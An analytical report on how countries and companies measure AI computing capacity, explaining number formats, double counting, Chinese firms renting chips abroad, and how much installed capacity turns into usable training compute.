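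The European Union's largest public machines belong partly to the EU, through its supercomputing partnership EuroHPC, and partly to the countries that host them. The June 2025 TOP500 list gives FP64 peaks of 930 PFLOPS for JUPITER in Germany, 532 for LUMI in Finland and 306 for Leonardo in Italy, or 1.8 EFLOPS together. Italy's largest machine on the list, HPC6, belongs to the oil company Eni, so adding up a country's TOP500 entries doesn't give its public computing capacity.

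When Nvidia announced JUPITER in 2023, it promised more than 90 exaflops for AI training. JUPITER also uses GH200s, so the same method works. Its 4,801,344 listed cores correspond to 23,536 chips, which have 93 EFLOPS of sparse FP8 and 23 EFLOPS of dense FP16. JUPITER is a little over four times as large as Isambard-AI in either unit, and the two can be safely compared as long as both figures are in AI exaflops.

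The state research institute AIST gives the peak of Japan's ABCI 3.0 supercomputer, which opened in January 2025, as 6.2 EFLOPS in half precision. This is a dense FP16 figure, so it can be compared directly with other dense FP16 figures. It can't be compared directly with Britain's figure of 21 EFLOPS for Isambard-AI, which would make Isambard-AI appear more than three times as fast. ABCI 3.0 is actually the larger machine by about 12 per cent, based on its 6,128 H200s, which have the same peak rate as H100s.

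Japan's better-known machine, Fugaku, contains no GPUs and has an FP64 peak of 537 PFLOPS. Like China's LX2, its processors run four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64, so Fugaku's FP16 peak is about 2.1 EFLOPS, roughly a third of ABCI 3.0's.

Since 2024, the EU's revised Energy Efficiency Directive has required operators of private data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report data such as electricity and water use. China's survey starts at 250 kW and the proposed American one at 1 MW, so the three would cover different sets of data centres even if they collected the same data.

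### Chips, money and gigawatts

South Korea's best-known figure is the more than 260,000 GPUs in plans that Nvidia and the Korean government announced in October 2025. Up to 50,000 were for government projects, and the rest were for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. The figure covers planned purchases, so it doesn't include the chips the country already had, and delivery takes years. It also doesn't specify the GPU model, which affects the total compute. For example, 50,000 chips would provide 49 EFLOPS of dense FP16 if they were all H100s and 112 if they were all B200s.

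India also counts GPUs, but for a different purpose. Its IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, had signed up more than 38,000 by late 2025. Private companies own these chips, and the government pays part of the rent for researchers and start-ups. If all were H100s, they would total about 38 EFLOPS, but the pool includes several makers' chips, so the true figure could be well above or below that. Chips that Indian companies use for their own work are excluded unless the companies have offered them to the scheme.

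Canada's headline figure is in dollars. Its 2024 strategy for domestic AI compute set aside up to C$2 billion for public supercomputers, support for private data centres and help with users' bills. A budget is the hardest of these figures to convert to exaflops, because chip prices change from year to year and the money also pays for buildings, power connections and staff.

The Gulf states announce their AI plans in gigawatts of power. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, aims for 1.9 GW of data centres by 2030. These are targets for buildings and electricity supply. Machines as efficient as Isambard-AI would provide about 1,080 EFLOPS per gigawatt, but the campus might open in stages over many years, and newer chips perform more operations per watt.

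Russia's national AI strategy, as revised in February 2024, aims to raise the country's supercomputing capacity from 0.073 EFLOPS in 2022 to at least 1 EFLOPS in 2030. The target is probably in FP64, because the 2022 figure almost matches the combined FP64 Linpack scores of the seven Russian machines on that year's TOP500, about 0.074 EFLOPS. H100s with a combined FP64 peak of 1 EFLOPS would have an FP16 peak of about 15 EFLOPS. Russia's target is small beside Britain's 420 EFLOPS in either format, but comparing the published numbers directly exaggerates the gap.

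### The OECD's attempt at a common statistic

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that also sets statistical standards, has been working on a measure of national AI compute for several years. Its 2023 report, *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*, stated that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity. This was a fair description of the OECD's own members but not quite right overall, since CAICT had already published estimates for China and the world for 2021.

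The blueprint recommended that governments plan for capacity, effectiveness (such as skills and access) and resilience (such as security and energy supply). It also collected possible indicators and described the obstacles to comparing countries, but it didn't produce a number for any country.

In a later working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, Lehdonvirta and colleagues (2025) rank economies using a simpler method. They start with the cloud companies that hold a significant share of the world market. From public data, they list each company's cloud regions, which are physical hubs that hold its hardware, and the accelerators offered in each. They then count the regions in each country and sort economies into categories by what is available.

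This count has advantages over national statistics. It uses the same method everywhere, its data are public, and no ministry can choose a flattering format. An outsider could repeat it next year and see what had changed.

But the method counts a cloud region with 500 H100s the same as one with 50,000. The paper's accelerator groups are also broad. OECD's *AI compute* page puts the H100 and the B300 in the same group, although the B300 is 2.3 times as fast in FP16. The method is useful for showing that a country has no advanced chips in its public clouds, but it can't show how far one well-supplied country is ahead of another.

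The OECD's count also covers only public clouds. It leaves out clusters that companies build for themselves, such as Colossus, and machines that governments advertise, such as Isambard-AI and JUPITER. Most government figures leave out the clouds that the OECD counts.

The United States and China host nearly half of the world's AI-ready cloud regions, according to OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country*. CAICT estimated from shipments that the two countries had 76 per cent of the world's AI capacity in 2023. CAICT's average for Chinese servers is probably too high, and the two figures differ in date and scope. But the gap is in the expected direction, because American and Chinese companies own many of the largest clusters, and counting regions gives those clusters no extra weight.

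### Which figures cover a whole country?

Of the figures below, only China's uses operations per second and is meant to include private data centres. The American, European and British figures that cover private sites are all in units of electricity.

| Country | Published figure | Kind of figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,592 EFLOPS, FP16 | Stock, September 2026 | Public and private data centres that report |
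| United States | 176 TWh | Estimate for 2023 | All data centres, with or without AI chips |
| United States | 6.8 EFLOPS, FP64 | Stock, June 2025 | Three public supercomputers |
| European Union | Energy data from sites of 500 kW or more | Yearly reports since 2024 | Public and private data centres |
| European Union | Over 90 AI exaflops (23 EFLOPS in dense FP16) | Maker's figure for JUPITER, 2023 | One public supercomputer |
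| United Kingdom | 21 AI exaflops (5.4 EFLOPS in dense FP16) | Stock, 2025 | Public machines |
| United Kingdom | 420 AI exaflops | Target for 2030 | Public machines and rented cloud |
| United Kingdom | 6 GW | Forecast of need for 2030 | All AI-capable data centres |
| Japan | 6.2 EFLOPS, dense FP16 | Stock, 2025 | One public supercomputer |
| South Korea | 260,000 GPUs | Purchase plan, 2025 | The government and four companies |
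| India | 38,000 GPUs | Stock, 2025 | Private chips in a subsidised rental scheme |
| Canada | C$2 billion | Budget, 2024 | Public machines and subsidies |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW | Target | One campus |
| Russia | 1 EFLOPS, probably FP64 | Target for 2030 | Supercomputers |

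## What do company figures count, and whose compute is it?

A company's compute figure may cover chips it owns, chips it rents, chips that partners have connected to its platform, or chips it hopes to install. China's telecom operators report compute in EFLOPS, while American cloud companies mostly report spending, gigawatts or numbers of chips. Several companies can report the same machine, so adding their figures may overstate a country's total. A national total also depends on how it counts chips located in one country but used by customers in another. Chinese firms may rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, and China's official figure probably leaves them out.

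### China's telecom operators

China's three big state-controlled telecom operators publish their AI capacity with their financial results. The table gives their mid-2026 figures, from China Mobile's *2026 Interim Results* (2026), China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) and China Unicom's *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026).

| Operator | AI capacity, EFLOPS | Format stated | What the figure includes |
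|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 112.7 | FP16 | Self-built and rented capacity |
| China Telecom | over 118.8 | none | "Self-owned and accessed" capacity |
| China Telecom, own capacity only | 70.8 | none | Self-owned capacity |
| China Unicom | over 45 | none | Not stated |

All three put the EFLOPS figure in the chairman's statement, outside the accounts. China Mobile's is the clearest because it gives the number format and has a footnote explaining that the total includes rented machines, though it doesn't give the rented share. A year earlier, China Mobile had built 33.3 of its 61.3 EFLOPS itself, so about 46 per cent was rented. If that share hasn't changed, it owns about 61 of its 112.7 EFLOPS.

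China Telecom's larger figure is for Xirang, a platform that sends customers' work to computers with more than 20 types of chip. Of the 118.8 EFLOPS, 48 (40 per cent) are "accessed" capacity, which apparently means other organisations' machines connected to the platform. China Telecom is slightly ahead of China Mobile on the headline figures, but the order could easily change if both counted only what they own.

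The glossaries in China Telecom's *Interim Report 2025* (2025) and its half-year report for 2026 define EFLOPS and FLOPS, respectively, without stating the numerical precision. The company most likely uses FP16, since MIIT does. If it counted in FP8, its 118.8 EFLOPS would be about 59 in FP16.

China Telecom's growth rate is uncertain too. It reported 77 EFLOPS of self-owned and accessed computing power in mid-2025, but that figure seems to include ordinary servers and supercomputers as well as AI machines. The 2026 figure covers only AI capacity, so the 54 per cent growth calculated from the two figures is probably too low for AI. The company's own AI capacity is a better basis for measuring growth. It rose by 24.8 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026 to reach 70.8, up from 46 at the start of the year.

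China Unicom reported 45 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 and said six months later that the total had "exceeded 45". In between, it spent about 8.9 billion yuan (roughly $1.2 billion) on computing, over 80 per cent more than in the same period of 2025. Some of the money will have gone into buildings and ordinary servers, but it is hard to believe that almost none of it bought AI chips, so the later figure may just repeat the earlier one.

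### Converting dollars, megawatts and chips

American cloud companies rarely publish their total compute in operations per second. Analysts have to estimate it from spending, power or chip counts, and each conversion needs an assumption about the hardware.

Estimating a site's compute from its power requires an assumption about its chips. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, with an estimated 584,000 H100e, 473 MW of computing equipment and a capital cost of $17.9 billion. That is about 578 EFLOPS of dense FP16, or 1.2 EFLOPS per megawatt and $31 million per EFLOPS. An analyst who knew only the 473 MW and assumed H100 servers would get about 374 EFLOPS, roughly a third less, because Epoch AI thinks the site also has B300s, which do more arithmetic per watt.

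Spending is harder to convert into exaflops than power is. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that the largest American cloud companies are putting more than $21 billion into AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. At the Johor site's cost per exaflop, this would buy about 680 exaflops. But companies announce investments years before they install the chips, and Tan doesn't say what share will be spent on them.

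Even careful outside estimates of a company's compute have wide margins of error. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the capacity of Google's own TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That range spans 1.4 million H100e, or about 1,400 EFLOPS, which is more than half of China's official total for September 2026.

### Finding the format behind a headline

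Vendors advertise single clusters in operations per second, usually at the highest rate on the data sheet. In October 2025 Oracle (2025), an American software and cloud company, announced Zettascale10, a cluster with up to 800,000 Nvidia GPUs and a peak performance of up to 16 zettaFLOPS. A zettaFLOPS is 1,000 EFLOPS, so the cluster would appear to have six times China's official AI capacity, but Oracle doesn't give a number format in its announcement.

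Dividing the total by the number of chips reveals it:

16 × 10^21 ÷ 800,000 = 2 × 10^16 operations per second, or 20 PFLOPS per GPU

The table compares this with the rates of one GPU in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the cabinet of 72 Blackwell chips described earlier. Each rate is the whole cabinet's rate divided by 72.

| Format | One GPU, PFLOPS | 800,000 GPUs, EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| FP16, dense | 2.5 | 2,000 |
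| FP16, sparse, or FP8, dense | 5 | 4,000 |
| FP8, sparse, or FP4, dense | 10 | 8,000 |
| FP4, sparse | 20 | 16,000 |

Only the sparse FP4 rate fits Oracle's figure. heise's *Zettascale10* likewise reports that Oracle added up the FP4 rate of each Blackwell chip. TechRadar's *Oracle claims to have the largest AI supercomputer in the cloud* also divides the total by the number of chips, and suggests the result matches the GB300, a later Blackwell product. Which chip Oracle used makes no difference here, since both have a dense FP16 rate of 2.5 PFLOPS each in Nvidia's 72-chip cabinets.

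In the unit that China uses, Zettascale10 would therefore have about 2,000 EFLOPS, an eighth of the headline figure and roughly three-quarters of China's 2,592. It was still a plan when Oracle announced it. Oracle was taking orders for delivery in the second half of 2026, and its disclaimer warns customers not to rely on the description when they buy. According to heise, the project's flagship, the Stargate site that Oracle runs with OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, will have 450,000 GPUs. That would be about 1,125 EFLOPS.

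Dividing total compute by the number of chips doesn't always identify the number format. A result of 10 PFLOPS per GPU could mean sparse FP8 or dense FP4, but both convert to 2.5 PFLOPS of dense FP16, so the ambiguity wouldn't affect a comparison with China's figure. The method also requires the chip count and model. China Telecom gives neither for its 70.8 EFLOPS, so outsiders can't test that figure this way.

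### How one chip becomes three

Suppose a leasing company, Alder, buys 8,000 H100s with a combined peak of 7.9 EFLOPS. Alder has no buildings, so it puts them in a data centre owned by Birch. It rents all of them to Cedar, a cloud company that sells computing time to the public. This is an ordinary arrangement.

| Company | Role | What it tells investors | EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Owner of the chips | "We own 7.9 EFLOPS" | 7.9 |
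| Birch | Data-centre operator | "Our site hosts 7.9 EFLOPS" | 7.9 |
| Cedar | Cloud reseller | "Our cloud offers 7.9 EFLOPS" | 7.9 |
| Sum | | | 23.7 |

Each company's figure is accurate, but their sum is three times the real capacity. If Cedar also connected its cloud to a platform like Xirang, the platform's operator could report the same chips a fourth time. An analyst can avoid this by counting only one role, such as owners, but then needs every company to state which of its chips it owns.

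The Chinese operators' figures carry the same risk. Their headline numbers add up to 276.5 EFLOPS, or 12.7 per cent of the 2,185 that MIIT reported for June 2026. Without China Telecom's accessed capacity and an estimated 52 EFLOPS of rented capacity at China Mobile, the sum would be about 177 EFLOPS, or 8 per cent. A company that rents machines to China Mobile could also have connected them to Xirang. Neither operator names the machines' owners, so readers cannot tell how often this happens.

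MIIT's survey should be more reliable because it collects data by site, so it would count Alder's chips once, through Birch's data centre. It could still count them twice if Birch and Cedar both registered the centre, or miscount them if Birch didn't know what its tenant had installed.

American figures overlap in a similar way, because AI developers use chips that cloud companies own. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, and that Anthropic gets its from Google and Amazon. Adding a developer's compute to that of its suppliers would count many chips twice. Subtracting the suppliers' whole capacity would overcorrect, because they also have other customers. In Oracle's announcement, an OpenAI vice-president calls the Abilene machine "our joint supercluster with Oracle", so both companies can fairly count it.

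### Location, ownership and use

"National compute" can mean the chips in a country, the chips its companies own, or the chips its companies use. These totals can differ widely because companies can keep chips abroad or rent them from others. For example, a developer in Shanghai can rent a chip in Indonesia through a cloud service.

*Geopolitics of AI* summarises two Epoch AI results that are easy to confuse. By location, 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. By ownership, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The 72 and 71 per cent cover different sets of chips, because the five companies have data centres abroad and some of the largest American clusters, such as Colossus, belong to others.

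Cloud companies don't publish their customers' shares of compute, so there is no comparable percentage for use. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their compute served firms headquartered in China, and none gave a figure.

Tan describes several cases of Chinese companies renting chips abroad. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, uses about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, so this compute is Indonesian by location but Chinese by use. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. Their combined dense FP16 peak is about 34 EFLOPS, three-quarters of what China Unicom reports for its entire AI business. A count of chips in China should exclude both clusters.

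Epoch AI used satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements to estimate the size of the Johor site, but lists the owner of the chips as unknown. A count by location would credit Malaysia with about 578 EFLOPS, more than 100 times the capacity of Britain's Isambard-AI, but would not show whether any Malaysian developer can use that capacity.

### Why Chinese firms can rent chips they can't buy

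American export controls apply to the movement of chips, and renting computing time does not count as an export. BIS, the agency that runs the controls, could add conditions on remote use to licences for exported chips, but Tan finds that it has not. BIS has even less power over data centres in the United States, because selling chips to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

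*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) notes that the United States bars Chinese customers from buying Blackwell chips and reportedly limits licences for the older H200 to 75,000 chips per customer, but that Chinese companies face no limit on renting either.

The proposed Remote Access Security Act would redefine exports to include remote access, which would let BIS require licences for cloud services. The House of Representatives passed a first version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. By May 2026 the House had passed a revised version.

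### How much do Chinese firms rent?

ChinaTalk's median estimate is about 1,026,000 H100e (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), or about 1,015 EFLOPS in dense FP16 (range about 590 to 1,780). The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input from a set range and adds the values up. The median is the middle of the many totals this produces.

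ChinaTalk's inputs include clusters that Chinese companies have built or rented abroad. The range for INF Tech's cluster is narrow because its chip count is public. The largest source of uncertainty is a cluster in Johor that Oracle provides for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk also includes ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and for rentals in American, European and other Asian data centres, based partly on tender documents. It then multiplies the result by a factor to account for undiscovered rentals. That factor is a judgement, and changing it would change the median.

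King sets a lower and an upper bound instead. The lower bound, 670,000 H100e, is the sum of rentals that journalists and companies have reported. The upper bound, calculated by subtraction, is everything Chinese firms could rent in principle.

| Step | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| American AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 | about 20 |
| Without chips sold to China and to companies that don't rent them out | about 16 |
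| Without the compute that American frontier labs use | about 11 |
| After sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers | about 9 |

Chinese firms would reach the 9 million only if they rented every available chip, so it is not a plausible high estimate. King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000 if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's 1.8 million, by contrast, is the top of the likely range from its simulation.

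The two estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because both rely on press reports of the same deals and King cites ChinaTalk's result. Both date from the first half of 2026 and may already be too low. By October the Johor site alone had 584,000 H100e, 57 per cent of ChinaTalk's median. Epoch AI doesn't identify the site's tenants, so the site may or may not be the ByteDance cluster.

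Percentages are less reliable than the counts because they depend on the estimate of compute already in China. King calculates that ChinaTalk's million rented H100e would raise the compute available to China by at least 80 per cent, which implies no more than about 1.3 million H100e inside the country. ChinaTalk puts that total at about 1.8 million, in which case the rentals add 56 per cent.

### Which count suits which question?

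For industrial policy, it is usually right to count compute by location. A ministry that plans power lines, or wants hospitals to process patients' records under domestic law, needs to know how much compute is in the country. MIIT's figure, which seems to count by location, suits this purpose. Ownership matters more if the aim is to build up national cloud companies, since the owner earns the rent and chooses the customers. A country like Malaysia can do very well when compute is counted by location and poorly when it is counted by ownership.

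Assessing export controls requires two counts. The rules are based on location, so an official who wants to know whether chips are getting into China should count the chips there. To find out whether the rules hold back Chinese developers, the official should count the compute those developers use, wherever it is. By ChinaTalk's numbers, they use about 2.8 million H100e, compared with 1.8 million in China. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close this gap of about 1 million H100e.

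That gap is hard to measure for the same reasons it would be hard to police. Tan notes that a customer can hide behind a shell company, disguise its internet address or split its work among several data centres. ChinaTalk wants the government to require cloud companies to identify their customers, if only to get a credible number. Opponents of cloud controls reply that such checks would raise costs for American providers and could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips. Tan also mentions that if access stays open, American intelligence agencies may learn something about Chinese AI work on American clouds. These arguments are about restricting access, so requiring providers to report only totals, without naming customers or limiting access, would avoid some of the objections. Providers would still have to find out who their customers are.

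**Forecasting what a country's developers can train** requires counting the compute they use, wherever it is. A forecast for China based on MIIT's figure would miss the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, which are often better than those they can buy at home. These chips seem useful for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts this because of signal delay between China and the data centres. During training, chips exchange data mainly within their own cluster, and a developer in Beijing only has to send instructions and data and collect the result. The delay would matter if one run were split between distant sites. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which is good evidence that distance doesn't prevent such training. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle,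 as a reader of ChinaTalk's article suggested.

Training capacity depends on the size of each cluster as well as the total compute. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt an existing model but, as Tan notes, far too few to train a new frontier model. A million H100e spread over hundreds of small rentals would support less ambitious training than the same number in a few large clusters.

Rented compute can also disappear faster than owned compute. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years, but a change in American law could end those contracts early. A forecast to 2030 should therefore include a case in which Chinese developers have only the chips they hold at home.

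## How much installed capacity can be used to train models?

Probably only a few per cent of China's installed AI capacity turns into useful arithmetic in large training runs. In the worked example below, 1,000 EFLOPS of installed capacity yields about 40 EFLOPS, and defensible assumptions give anything from 3 to 160. The losses come in five steps:

usable training compute = installed capacity × powered × in use × clustered × training × MFU

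| Step | What the share measures |
|---|---|
| Powered | Installed chips that have electricity and are switched on |
| In use | Powered chips that run work for their owner or a paying customer |
| Clustered | Chips in use that sit in a group large enough to train a big model |
| Training | Time those clusters spend on training rather than on serving users |
| MFU | Peak arithmetic that a training run turns into useful arithmetic |

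China publishes no official figure for any of these shares.

### Are the chips powered and in use?

Electricity is not a serious limit for China as a whole. Its computing centres used 170 TWh in 2025, according to a government energy report described in UDN's *大陸算力網絡 平均增速39%* (2026). That is an average of 19.4 GW, including cooling and other overheads. In China's largest sites, total consumption is 1.34 times that of the computing equipment alone, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). At that ratio, the equipment drew about 14.5 GW, roughly half of what the racks could supply in mid-2025.

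AI chips need only a small part of this. The 1,590 EFLOPS that China reported for the end of 2025 would draw about 2 GW if it all came from H100s and perhaps 3 GW if it all came from Ascend 910Bs. A site can still lack a grid connection, but few Chinese chips are likely to be idle for lack of power.

**Rack occupancy.** The official occupancy rate of 71.4 per cent should not be used to reduce the 2,185 EFLOPS total, because empty racks contain no chips and so add nothing to it. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) printed the rate directly below the total as the "utilization rate of computing facilities", so a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that 1,560 EFLOPS were busy.

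The rate does show how well data-centre builders have matched demand, and it has improved slowly. CAICT's blue book put the national average at nearly 60 per cent at the end of 2023 and the rate for the eight hub regions at about 63 per cent in mid-2024. In 2026 only seven provinces were above 75 per cent, according to a CAICT analysis reported in UDN's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026).

**Chip use.** The share of chips running someone's work would be more informative. Press reports in 2025 put it at 20 to 30 per cent for many Chinese AI centres. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review reported, citing Chinese media, that up to 80 per cent of newly built capacity was unused. These figures describe the worst-hit or newest centres, so the national share of chips in use is probably higher.

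CAICT found in November 2025 that use varies greatly and lags at centres led by local governments. This finding is vaguer, but it comes from a body that advises the government. CAICT blamed a habit of putting construction ahead of operation, and urged local officials to find out which industries needed computing before they built. The exceptions included a centre in Ningbo that reported more than 80 per cent use, and one in the small city of Lichuan that passed 80 per cent within three months of offering DeepSeek's models. CAICT chose these centres as success stories, so they show that high use is possible but not how common it is.

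By mid-2026 the complaint had reversed. 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, quotes Dong Longfei, a senior vice-president at the chipmaker Moore Threads, as saying that computing power is in short supply. Dong has a commercial reason to say this, so evidence from a buyer is stronger. Tencent's investment grew by only 3 per cent in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan (about $11 billion), and missed its target because the company couldn't get enough GPUs, according to 中国证券报 (2026), a Chinese financial newspaper. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told the newspaper that demand was exploding but supply was still a constraint.

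Some computing capacity can sit idle even during a shortage. ServerNews, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported in September 2026 that data centres built under the programme to move computing to western China were standing idle and had trouble selling their capacity. A company that wants thousands of linked Nvidia chips has little use for a few hundred older Chinese ones in another province. Moving a model from one maker's chips to another's means rewriting much of its code, and CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) lists this cost as one of the industry's main problems. The share of chips in use has almost certainly risen since 2025, but nobody has published by how much. The worked example uses 60 per cent.

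### Are they in a large enough cluster?

A training run uses thousands of chips in parallel. Each holds part of the model or part of the data, and after every step the chips must exchange results before any can continue. They therefore need fast links, which usually means being on one network at one site.

According to CAICT, training a general model with 100 billion weights or more requires at least about 10,000 high-end accelerators, with a combined speed in the exaflops. A centre with about 0.1 EFLOPS is enough to train or adapt models of up to roughly ten billion weights, and to run finished ones. CAICT puts training at this smaller scale at 90 per cent of all training work, by number of jobs.

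China's MIIT counted 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerator cards each in June 2026, CCTV News reported. The count at the end of 2025 was 42. ServerNews wrote that China had built all 52 within a year, which can't be right if 42 already existed six months earlier. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026) still gave the number as 52 in November, although national capacity had grown by 407 EFLOPS since June.

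These sites hold at least 520,000 cards. That is at least 196 EFLOPS (9 per cent of the June total) if every card is an Ascend 910B, or 514 EFLOPS (24 per cent) if every card is an H100. The real share is higher because many sites will be well above the threshold. If the average site had 22,000 Ascend 910Cs, the share would be 40 per cent.

The number of cards at a site is also only an upper limit on the size of its clusters. MIIT's count of 42 covers facilities, and 10,000 cards in one building could belong to several customers, come from different makers or sit on separate networks. The end-2025 figure of 52 refers to clusters, so part of the increase may come from a looser definition.

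CAICT's blue book sets the minimum size of an official "intelligent computing centre" at 500 AI cards, but its threshold for training a large general model is 10,000. A province could open ten centres of the minimum size and report 5,000 cards, but have no centre large enough to train such a model.

CAICT's figure of 10,000 cards is a minimum for training a frontier model, and it is out of date. By CAICT's account, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 25,000 A100s for 100 days. Those chips had a combined peak of 7.8 EFLOPS. CAICT also says the computation used for leading models grows about 4.1-fold a year, so a cluster that is just big enough one year is about a quarter of the required size the next. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus had 25 times the peak compute of the GPT-4 cluster.

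China's largest known domestic clusters are closer to the GPT-4 level. China Mobile's centre in Harbin has 6.93 EFLOPS, equivalent to about 18,400 Ascend 910Bs at 376 TFLOPS each. CAICT calls it the largest single cluster of any telecom operator in the world. The supercomputer maker Sugon exhibited a 100,000-card system in July 2026, but that doesn't show that any customer is running one.

If distant clusters could train one model together, the threshold would matter less. CAICT reports that China Unicom tested this over 300 km and kept more than 95 per cent of the speed of a single cluster, and that China Mobile trained a model with 70 billion weights across sites at more than 98 per cent of single-cluster speed. Fang Lei of the computing company Jiuzhang told 中国证券报 that model developers could now buy capacity from several suppliers and use it as one. The two tests suggest that two neighbouring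 sites of 10,000 chips could work as one of nearly 20,000. They don't show that China could combine its 52 large sites, because CAICT gives no chip counts for them and the traffic between sites grows with the number of chips.

Installed capacity is also split among owners. Blablová and Rahman note that dozens of Chinese developers share the supply of Ascend chips. Ten rival developers with 10,000 chips each can't train a model that needs 100,000 chips unless someone makes them cooperate.

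### Training or inference?

The share of compute used for training is one of the least certain numbers in the calculation. Published values for China range from 27 to more than 70 per cent.

| Figure | Training share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT, 2023 | 41% | World AI capacity (357 of 875 EFLOPS) |
| IDC forecast for 2025 | 27.4% | AI capacity in China |
| IDC forecast for 2026 | 37.8% | AI capacity in the cloud |
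| CAICT, April 2026 | over 70% | Current demand for computing power |
| Liu Wenqiang's forecast for 2030 | 15% | AI computing in China |

In its April 2026 report, CAICT puts training at over 70 per cent of current demand and expects the proportions of training and inference to reverse, but a footnote to the same passage cites IDC's forecast that inference would already take 72.6 per cent of Chinese capacity in 2025. The figures may differ because CAICT's seems to cover only large models, while IDC's also includes the many Chinese AI servers that do simpler inference.

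Recent growth has been weighted towards inference. Chinese services processed about 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) a day in early 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to National Data Administration figures that CAICT quotes. If a model uses 40 billion weights per token, it performs about 80 billion operations per token. At 140 trillion tokens a day, that is 1.1 × 10^25 operations a day, or roughly 130 EFLOPS running around the clock.

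This is 7 per cent of the 1,882 EFLOPS installed at the time. But inference rarely reaches a high share of peak performance. If the chips delivered a fifth of their peak, serving those tokens would occupy about 650 EFLOPS, a third of the national total. Both assumptions are guesses. Providers also reduce the domestic compute they need by storing results for text they have already processed, and some serve users from chips abroad. Even so, the calculation makes it hard to believe that inference on large models is still a minor use.

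Training and inference also overlap more than they used to. Developers now improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and is trained to favor what worked. Producing the attempts is inference, and small groups of chips can do it separately. Scattered chips are therefore somewhat more useful for making new models than the chain implies.

### How much arithmetic does a run get from its chips?

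Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of peak performance that a training run turns into useful arithmetic:

MFU = operations the model requires ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds)

Training a standard language model takes about 6 × weights × tokens operations. For each token, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and in about four more operations to calculate how the weights should change.

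Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens. This required 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12, or 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta reports using 30.84 million H100-hours for the model. At 989 TFLOPS each, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time, so the MFU over the whole effort was about 35 per cent.

Developers normally report the MFU of a run while it is going well, which is higher. The figures below come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) and Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025).

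| Run | Chips | Reported MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 405 billion weights | 8,192 to 16,384 H100s | 38 to 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 39 or 44% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, before tuning | about 4,000 Ascends | 18.9% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, after tuning | about 6,000 Ascends | 30.0% |

The higher of DeepSeek's two figures also counts operations on later words, which the model ignores. Both figures are relative to the H800's FP16 peak, although DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8. They would be half as large relative to the FP8 peak, so an MFU, like an exaflop figure, is ambiguous unless the number format is given.

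CAICT surveyed Chinese practice and similarly found that clusters generally perform poorly on this measure. It reported that 40 to 50 per cent counts as fairly excellent and that a few operators had passed 50 per cent under special conditions. Huawei, which makes the Ascend chip, reported the 30 per cent figure from work by its own engineers, so an ordinary customer would probably get less.

MFU differs from the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software displays, which is the share of time in which a chip is doing any work. A chip can show 100 per cent GPU utilisation while performing a quarter of the arithmetic it could.

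**Even a single chip runs below its theoretical peak.** In a test of pure matrix multiplication, an H100 reaches 700 to 750 TFLOPS, or 70 to 75 per cent of peak, according to measurements that Blablová and Rahman cite. DeepSeek's tests found that the Ascend 910C had 60 per cent of the H100's performance. Blablová and Rahman apply that percentage to the H100's theoretical peak, and so estimate that the 910C reaches about 593 TFLOPS, or 80 per cent of its own peak. If DeepSeek compared the two chips' actual speeds, the 910C would reach about 435 TFLOPS, or 58 per cent of its peak.

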